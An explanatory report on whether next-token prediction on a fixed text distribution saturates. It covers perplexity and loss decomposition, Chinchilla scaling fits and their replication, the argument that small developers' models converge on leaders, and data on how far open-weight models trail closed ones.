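# Can next-token prediction on a fixed distribution keep producing new capabilities, or does it saturate?

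## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its gpt-oss models, which it trained on trillions of tokens of text. Most of the training is next-token prediction, in which developers run existing text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability.

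Much of modern AI rests on next-token prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Researchers disagree about whether this training can keep producing new capabilities. Text is partly unpredictable, so prediction error has a lower limit, and a model already close to that limit can improve its predictions only slightly. Some researchers conclude that abilities must level off along with the error. Their argument assumes that developers keep the same kind of text and the same training goal and add only scale. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, express this assumption in the phrase "fixed-distribution next-token objective".

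### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard score for predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token. The model receives "I" and produces its probabilities; the scorer looks up the one that it gave to "really", then does the same for each later word. Suppose the results are these (the probabilities are invented):

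| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The three logarithms add up to 6.908, and their average is 2.303. That average is the loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.303 = 10: on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. For a text of N tokens, Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes the two quantities as

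L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

PP = e^L

where wᵢ is the token at position i. Each quantity determines the other, and for that reason Pachocki and others use the names interchangeably. Lower is better for both.

Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling the probability of the right token always lowers that token's contribution by 0.693, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. A model that gives zero probability to a token that occurs has an infinite loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Loss measures how well a model's probabilities fit a text, whereas a capability is a kind of task that a model can do reliably, such as adding long numbers or repairing a faulty program.

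Cross-entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability, called its surprisal, is the minimum number of bits needed to store that token, provided that whoever decodes the file has the same model. Cross-entropy is average surprisal, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text, which is why Pachocki can speak of predictors and compressors together.

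### The part of the loss that training can reduce

Imagine that the text comes from a source with a definite probability for every possible continuation. Call these true probabilities p₀, and the model's probabilities p_A. The expected loss then splits into two terms, as Gundlach and colleagues set out in an appendix:

H(p₀, p_A) = H(p₀) + D_KL(p₀ ‖ p_A)

Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the text. Entropy is the average surprisal of a perfect predictor, one whose probabilities match the source exactly. KL divergence is the extra average surprisal that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

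The expected loss at each position in a text is the sum of entropy and KL divergence. Suppose that after "I really like" the source continues with "chocolate" half the time and "music" the other half, while the model gives "chocolate" 80% and "music" 20%. The expected loss is −½ ln 0.8 − ½ ln 0.2 = 0.916. The source's entropy accounts for ln 2 = 0.693 of this, and KL divergence for the remaining 0.223. KL divergence is called the reducible loss because training can remove it by moving the model's probabilities to 50–50. Entropy is the irreducible loss because no amount of training will reveal which of the two equally likely words comes next.

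For real text, p₀ is an idealisation. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that the statistics of the text do not drift and that they can be learned from a long enough sample. They call this a good approximation, but note that a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, which breaks the assumption. The true probabilities are also unknown in practice, so we can measure only the sum of the two terms.

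Greene's measurements illustrate the difficulty. Greene used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, to compress three texts: English news articles from 2026, a papal encyclical of May 2026, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The results are in bits per byte of raw text, so uncompressed text scores 8.

| Model | News | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
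| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Larger models predict every text better. Since the entropy of a text does not depend on the model, the whole improvement is a fall in KL divergence. Differences between texts in the same row are harder to interpret. The largest model uses about three times as many bits for Joyce's invented language as for the news, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from real unpredictability and how much from the model's poor fit to an unusual book. A better model might lower the 1.87 a great deal or hardly at all.

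### What is fixed and what may grow

A fixed distribution means that p₀ stays the same: training text keeps coming from the same sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, in the same proportions. A fixed objective means that the loss function stays the same. Here it is the average negative log-probability of the next token. Everything else may change. Developers may add parameters, train on more tokens from the same mixture, use more compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), and find more efficient algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues count algorithmic improvements as a multiplier on compute, because a better algorithm reaches the same loss with fewer operations.

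Training on ten times as much text from the same mixture keeps the distribution fixed, but using the same amount of text with a larger share of code changes it, even though the training objective and program are identical. Raschka mentions working out how much code to put into the training mix as an example of the "fairly boring work" that may bring further gains. Under the strict definition, that work changes the distribution, so a laboratory can stop using a fixed distribution while still training by next-token prediction.

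A fixed training distribution is easily confused with a fixed test set, which is text that developers hold out of training and use only for measurement. Developers can keep a test set unchanged for years while changing the training text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that the losses were measured on one fixed held-out dataset from OpenAI's own codebase. Using the same dataset makes the 13 losses comparable but doesn't ensure that the training text stayed the same, so a falling loss on such a test neither confirms nor refutes a prediction about training on a fixed distribution.

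Ivanov reports a critique that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov's own measurements on openly available models suggest that the choice of test text matters little, because perplexities on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture correlate strongly. These correlations don't show how much the training mixtures changed.

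The correlation may not hold for other texts. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains of English and code, because the usual practice of reporting one overall perplexity assumes that a result on one distribution extends to others. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions per page, which alone raises its loss per token. Greene avoids this problem by using bits per byte, and Ivanov normalises the scores for the same reason.

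### From base model to finished model

Next-token prediction on a large body of text, called pretraining, is only the first stage in making a present-day model. Developers start with random parameters and repeatedly have the model predict each token of a sequence, compute the loss, and adjust every parameter slightly to lower it. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a reward. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Finally, developers add a harness, which is software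 that gives the model tools and files. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

The published loss figures are for the base model. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, and the assumption of a fixed distribution and a fixed objective covers neither RL nor the harness. Seeing what the later stages add requires a measure of what finished models can do. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

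OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to RL. (Epoch AI itself lists o3 at 147.) For scale, Epoch AI estimates that about 13 points separate a model that scores 20% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI from one that scores 80%.

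Ivanov finds the same pattern beyond this one pair, across 19 openly available reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, those released a year later scored about 7 points higher on the ECI. So even a sound argument about pretraining does not apply directly to the models people use.

### Three claims that people run together

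"Saturation" can refer to the loss, to capabilities, or to the lead of large models over small ones.

The identity above implies that the loss on a fixed distribution cannot fall below the entropy of the text, so the total improvement still available is finite. The loss could still keep falling forever, in smaller and smaller steps. The identity also does not show how low the limit is, and Pachocki acknowledges in his own post that this floor is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor as one of four difficulties with perplexity limits that it identifies in the post.

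The claim that new capabilities stop appearing is much stronger, and it matters more for what AI will be able to do. It needs a further premise linking average loss to particular abilities. Gundlach and colleagues propose that predicting human text requires only so many abilities, and that models master narrower and less common ones as they grow. But they also allow that very small differences in overall loss may correspond to large differences in capability. For example, few tokens in a large body of text depend on elementary arithmetic, but a model has to internalise its rules to predict those few. If valuable abilities affect similarly few tokens, the loss curve can look almost flat while models are still acquiring them.

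The claim that large models lose their lead is about how they compare with smaller models, and both can keep improving while the gap narrows. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose budget grows every year with one who never spends more than $1,000. Both use the same distribution of text and benefit from the same progress in hardware and algorithms, and the paper concludes that the gap in loss eventually narrows. If the larger model's reducible loss falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the smaller one's falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the lead has halved although both models have improved. The lead in capability may not shrink at the same rate as the lead in loss. Gundlach and colleagues concede that in competitive games, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away from its rivals, because a small advantage in skill can decide who wins.

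## The case for saturation: diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach and colleagues quantify the saturation argument by comparing a leading developer with one limited to $1,000. The smaller developer's models, which they call "meek", can catch up only if extra compute yields smaller and smaller gains, so their argument about competition is also about the limits of next-token prediction.

### The formula and the growth rates

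The argument starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives the loss for an amount of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues use one based on the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Hoffmann and others worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text:

L(C) = 1070 · C^−0.155 + 1.7

The irreducible loss of 1.7 is an estimate from a curve fitted to training runs, not a direct measurement. The remaining loss is reducible, and is about 0.85 at 10^20 FLOP of training compute, 0.42 at 10^22, 0.20 at 10^24, 0.10 at 10^26 and 0.05 at 10^28. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves it. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP removes 0.10, and the next hundredfold removes only 0.05. At 10^28 FLOP the total loss is 1.75, and even a perfect predictor would improve on it by less than 3%.

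Compute also gets cheaper and more effective every year. The paper assumes that better hardware lets a dollar buy 1.4 times as many operations each year, and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Everyone benefits from both, but the leading developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. The paper gets this figure by dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the hardware factor of 1.4. That rate still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the yearly growth in compute spending at 4 times for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI in November 2026, although those figures cover all of each company's compute, not only its training runs.

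Multiplying the factors gives the growth in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year for a developer with a fixed budget, and by a factor of 14 for the leader.

### When the gap peaks

Suppose that both developers start with $1,000. At the paper's price of 10^17 operations per dollar, that buys 10^20 FLOP. After t years the difference between their losses is

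ΔL(t) = A · C₀^−α · [(g_h · g_alg)^−αt − (g_h · g_alg · g_i)^−αt]

where A is 1070, α is 0.155, C₀ is the starting compute, and g_h, g_alg and g_i are the growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. The irreducible loss cancels out because both developers face the same one. The gap starts at zero and opens as the leader's loss falls faster. Later the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, while the follower is still removing it, and the gap closes again. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

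t* = ln[ln(g_h · g_alg · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_alg)] / (α · ln g_i)

With the paper's values, the numerator is ln(2.64 / 1.37) = 0.658 and the denominator is 0.155 × 1.273 = 0.197, so the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. The formulas give these values over fifteen years:

| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.0 |
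| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 19 |

The formula for the peak doesn't include A or C₀, so the peak comes 3.3 years after a given budget was enough to train a leading model. The paper estimates that $1,000 was enough in 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, it puts the peak in the early to middle 2020s.

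The exponent matters a great deal. With the exponent of 0.057 from an earlier scaling law, which Kaplan and others published in 2020, the formula gives a peak after 9.1 years, which the paper rounds to about ten. The leader's later spending has little effect on the gap. If the leader stopped raising its budget after five years, the gap in year ten would be 0.064 instead of 0.088, although a leader that kept raising its budget would by then be spending 580 times as much as one that stopped.

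The result depends much more heavily on shared progress. If the follower gets the better hardware but none of the better algorithms, the same formula puts the gap's peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years, and the gap is still 0.49 after ten years. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) concede in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same research group, that secret algorithms and private data could slow smaller developers considerably. Convergence would still come in the long run, as long as some progress remains shared. The group has also found that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which in the model has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's investment.

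People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens, and assume that as prices fall, this budget pays for a model nine times larger each year. The optimal amount of training compute rises with roughly the square of model size, so a model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times more training compute. Eventually the user can afford to run the leading model, and the gap disappears.

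### From loss to capability

Gundlach and colleagues extend the argument from prediction error to capabilities by speculating that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls. They test this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by fitting a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to models' scores as a function of loss. As loss falls along this curve, the score changes little at first, then a lot, then hardly at all. The predicted gap in scores therefore appears late, grows large and then closes.

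The fit has weaknesses. The team did not have measured losses for these models, so it calculated them from each model's size and training data using the Chinchilla formula. The fitted curve also levels off at 80% because no model in the dataset had scored higher. Higher scores on the exam are possible, since GPT-5 scored 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, in figures that Epoch AI compiled in August 2025.

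A much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found the same shape. It used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute fit this boundary well on all six benchmarks. The boundary hardly moved from one period to the next on four of them, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics, so the same pretraining compute supported better results over time. Base models were close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it in mathematics, where training after pretraining accounted for much of the gap.

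The four stable boundaries count slightly against the assumption that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, since better algorithms should raise scores at fixed compute. But the later periods in the study lasted only three months each, and at that rate algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.3 over each one, which would be hard to see.

Many useful tasks need a series of correct steps. Gundlach and colleagues model a task with p steps by raising the score on one step to the power p, and find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer as p grows. If the leader gets each step right 99% of the time and the follower 95%, they complete a 50-step task 61% and 8% of the time. Once they reach 99.9% and 99.5% per step, those rates rise to 95% and 78%. Longer tasks delay convergence but don't prevent it, as long as task length stays fixed.

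The paper also estimates how much human text an ideal observer would need to decide which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the loss gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 79 after fifteen. The paper emphasises that this number grows exponentially in the long run, but 79 tokens is only a short paragraph. A real observer would need more text, though choosing specialised text would reduce the amount.

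The paper's evidence from released models is mixed. Using Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and the scores converged quickly. They had no cost data for training budgets, so they used the number of parameters instead. The gap by that measure seemed constant or growing, and they call the result inconclusive. Their formula predicts that the gap will peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, which they count as state of the art in 2023, so a gap that remained in 2025 fits the theory. But the gap in the MMLU-Pro data was largest in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit.

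The paper also limits its claim. In its theoretical model, developers converge because they all approach the same distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text written by models) change what a language model learns, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about whether its conclusions hold there. It also makes an exception for competitive games, though returns may diminish there too as players approach perfect play.

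### Absolute gap or ratio

In the table above, the gap in reducible loss falls from 0.20 at its peak to 0.09 in year ten, while the ratio rises from 1.9 to 7.2. The ratio equals g_i^αt, so it grows by 22% a year for as long as the leader keeps raising its investment at the assumed rate. The follower catches up if capability depends on the loss itself, but the leader pulls further ahead every year if each halving of the reducible loss adds the same amount of capability.

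Fogelson and colleagues give a simple model that helps to choose between these. It assumes that an answer has T tokens, all of which must be right, and that the tokens are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then e^−LT, where L is the reducible loss. For a ten-token answer, the losses in the table imply success rates of 11% for the leader and 1.5% for the follower after 3.3 years, 87% and 36% after ten years, and 98% and 70% after fifteen. The difference in success rates therefore grows from about 10 points to 51 while the difference in loss more than halves. It shrinks afterwards, but much later than the loss alone would suggest.

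When errors are rare, the error rate is approximately LT, so the ratio of the two models' error rates is the same as the ratio of their reducible losses. Scores of 99% and 99.9% look almost equal, but the first model fails ten times as often as the second. That difference may not matter to someone who checks every answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to leave a system running for thousands of steps.

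The follow-up paper formalizes the distinction by calling a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between two developers goes to zero when the compute of both grows exponentially at different rates, and "mighty" if it does not. It proves that any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that it varies smoothly and never falls as compute rises, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute (under a mild condition on how regularly it grows). If the two amounts of compute are bᵗ and aᵗ, their logarithms are t·log b and t·log a, and the gap between these keeps growing. The logarithms of those logarithms differ by a constant, log(log b / log a). A measure that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute grows much faster than log log C, so it is mighty.

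The gap between a leading model and a slower follower can widen on one measure while it narrows on another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Fogelson and colleagues use a trend in which the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed, both starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. With their constants, the leader's horizon is about 37 hours after five years and the follower's is 2.6 hours. After ten years, the horizons are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours. But on a task that takes a person four hours, the difference in their success rates falls from 47 percentage points in year five to 8 in year ten. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised, and they are not a forecast.

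Chess already provides an example of diminishing returns to compute. Engines may keep improving, and their ratings rising, over many orders of magnitude of compute. But a cheap smartphone can already beat any human champion, so the extra strength is useless to someone who only wants to beat people.

Some evidence suggests that general capability is closer to the logarithmic case. Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Ho and others in which a general capability score, inferred from many benchmarks, rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A score that depends on the logarithm of compute would rise this way if compute grew exponentially. However, this period begins with the first reasoning models, and models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year.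 Much of the increase may therefore come from reinforcement learning, which the saturation argument explicitly excludes.

The ratio can't grow forever either. In year twenty the leader's budget would be about $113 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. Once investment stops growing, both developers improve at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant and the absolute gap keeps shrinking. The formula alone supports only the conclusion that small developers eventually do about as well as large ones on tasks with a fixed standard of success. The large ones may still be gaining abilities, either by succeeding at longer tasks or by failing less often at the old ones.

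### How far behind the followers are

Most of the available data concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and researchers usually express how far these models trail the leading ones as a lag in time. The "Meek Models" formula predicts that after t years, a developer with a fixed budget has the effective compute that the leader had after 0.52t years. After ten years, the developer is predicted to be 4.8 years behind, with the lag still growing even as the gap in loss shrinks.

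Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points, or six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of 5 points on 1 September, and a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR. By Mozilla's fit, that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up if both trends continued.

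*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026, using a common scale from Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. On their release dates, Llama 3.1 405B had trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95, which shows no clear trend. Extrapolating an apparent trend is risky here. Dborin's *Prediction* had forecast that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured the 93-day lag.

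Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The British AI Security Institute also measured cyber capabilities and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Using 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The choice of test can evidently reverse the trend, since this analysis finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1, while Raschka's scale shows a longer lag for that model than for Llama 3.1.

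A fairly steady lag of several months does not confirm the fixed-budget theory, because most of these open-weight developers do not have fixed budgets and have kept up partly by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven times as much as Llama 2-70B in 2023. That much compute would cost $58 million at the paper's original price, and nearly $3 million even after nine years of cheaper hardware.

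Models that run on one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 match the theory more closely, although the limit applies to the cost of running them, not training them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these models equalled the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Whether their gap to the frontier is shrinking depends on the benchmark. Among the models Epoch lists, the gap on MMLU-Pro fell from 24 points in October 2023 to 5 in August 2025, while on Artificial Analysis's broader index it rose from 9 points to 16. Both scales have an upper limit, but scores on the broader index were much further from it, in the range where the S-curve predicts that gaps will still be growing.

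### Distillation and shared methods

Even if a cheap model fully caught up with an expensive one, that would not show that returns to compute had diminished, because the cheap model might have been trained on the expensive one's output. Developers often have a leading model write many answers and train a smaller model on them, which is usually called distillation. The smaller model is then no longer learning from a fixed distribution of human text, and its budget omits some of the spending on the leading model that went into its training data. If the leading model stopped improving or was withdrawn, the smaller model's progress might slow too.

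Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 94.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against 97.3% for R1 itself. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%.

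A rough calculation suggests that compute-poor companies do get some such help. At the paper's growth rate of 14-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.4-fold difference in effective compute. But Epoch AI puts the gap in actual compute between leading and compute-poor companies at about tenfold. Distillation, unusually efficient methods or training aimed at the benchmarks could each explain part of the remaining factor of four. Distillation's share is disputed. Interconnects argues that it made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training environments.

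Competitors also need time to copy a new method, whereas the theory assumes that algorithmic progress reaches everyone at once. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A competitor has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, and Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for the training run alone. Even a competitor with the same compute would be a few months behind, so a lag of that size is weak evidence about the shape of the loss curve.

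Two further biases make the followers look closer than they are. Open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks, which would explain the longer lags on private ones. The comparisons also include only released closed models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

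## The lowest loss that prediction can reach

The irreducible loss of 1.7 in the saturation argument comes from a fitted curve, because nobody can measure it directly. Direct measurement would require a model whose probabilities exactly matched those of the text's source, and a way to confirm the match. Researchers instead train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and calculate the value it approaches as model size and data go to infinity.

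### The Chinchilla formula and its replication

For the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and others trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss that comes from limited text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss. (Choosing the best N and D for each budget turns this into the compute-only formula of the previous section.)

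Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and got different values:

| | 2022 estimate | 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A, a | 406.4, 0.339 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| B, b | 410.7, 0.285 | 2,085.4, 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters | 1.921 | 1.974 |
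| of which reducible | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted loss, 1 trillion parameters | 1.795 | 1.878 |
| of which reducible | 0.101 | 0.061 |

The predictions are calculated here from the two formulas and assume 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla.

The 2022 fit went wrong because the team averaged the errors over its training runs instead of summing them, and the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. The same mistake produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the figure again and found an interval more than forty times as wide. The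 2022 study's main practical advice, to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, held up in both checks.

The replication raised E by only 0.12, or 7%, but for a model with a measured loss of 1.95 on this text, that halves the estimated room for improvement from 0.26 to 0.13. The replication's standard error for E is 0.03, so a range of two standard errors either way puts the remaining room between 0.07 and 0.19. An experiment could help decide between the two fits, because the 2022 formula predicts that a trillion-parameter model would reach a loss of 1.795, which is below the replication's estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach.

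Even a careful fit can leave the floor uncertain, because a high floor with a steep approach and a low floor with a gradual one can look almost identical over the range of models that researchers have trained. The replication fits this pattern, with both the higher E and the larger b. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for formulas that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these formulas to 300 times the largest training compute, equally good formulas differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

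Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two formulas whose estimates of the required compute differed by a factor of 75, even though both were within 1% of the best possible fit.

### Missing information

Even a precise value of E would apply only to one kind of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (Amram, Faroughy and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of data by their "learnable window", which is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, minus the irreducible loss. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the uniform model's loss is ln V. For the Chinchilla text, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that loss is 10.37, and subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.69 leaves a window of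 8.68.

Amram and colleagues trained similar models to predict jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Their vocabulary was almost the same size, but the fitted floor was 7.19 and the window only 3.20. A perfect predictor of jets would be as uncertain as if it had to choose among 1,330 equally likely tokens, compared with about 5 for the text. The smallest jet model, with 25,000 parameters, had already covered 98.4% of the window, so models up to 3,400 times larger could gain only the remaining 1.6%. Next-token prediction on a fixed distribution can therefore saturate early. However, the loss may not reflect every possible improvement, because models that classify jets keep improving with scale. The team suggests that rare features of jets may matter for classification while contributing very little to the average loss.

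Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides a model's loss into approximation error, which comes from too few parameters, estimation error, which comes from too little data, and irreducible error. The irreducible part is H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the output Y that remains after one has seen the input X. Majumdar's measure of a task's reliability ceiling is the share of the output's uncertainty that the input resolves:

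R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose an answer has 10 bits of uncertainty. The question resolves 7 of them, a document the model has not seen would resolve 2 more, and the last bit depends on the reader's taste. The ceiling is then 0.7. Giving the model the document raises the ceiling to 0.9, the highest any model can reach.

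By this measure, formal proofs and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1, while creative writing stays below 1 whatever the prompt contains. But two programs can pass the same tests with different variable names, and a next-token predictor's uncertainty about the names adds to its loss. The lowest possible loss can therefore be well above zero on a task that a model could perform perfectly.

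Majumdar finds a matching pattern in benchmark results. On most writing tests, the best models' scores have converged well below the maximum, while on every mathematics test where their scores have converged, the top score is near 100%. This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because models trained in similar ways could also level off at similar scores for other reasons.

### Does the entropy of text keep falling?

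A longer passage of preceding text also gives the predictor more information, so the irreducible loss depends on how far back it can look. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of an English text from the characters before it. Better guesses implied lower entropy, and he used the results to calculate upper and lower bounds on it. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), Shannon concluded that the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context.

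Wolfgang Hilberg interpreted the same results differently in 1990. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) reports that he saw about a dozen data points on a roughly straight line and conjectured that the entropy of a passage grows with the square root of its length. A passage four times as long would contain only twice as much information, so its entropy per character would be half as large. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the entropy per character would fall toward zero, and so would the irreducible loss of a predictor with unlimited context.

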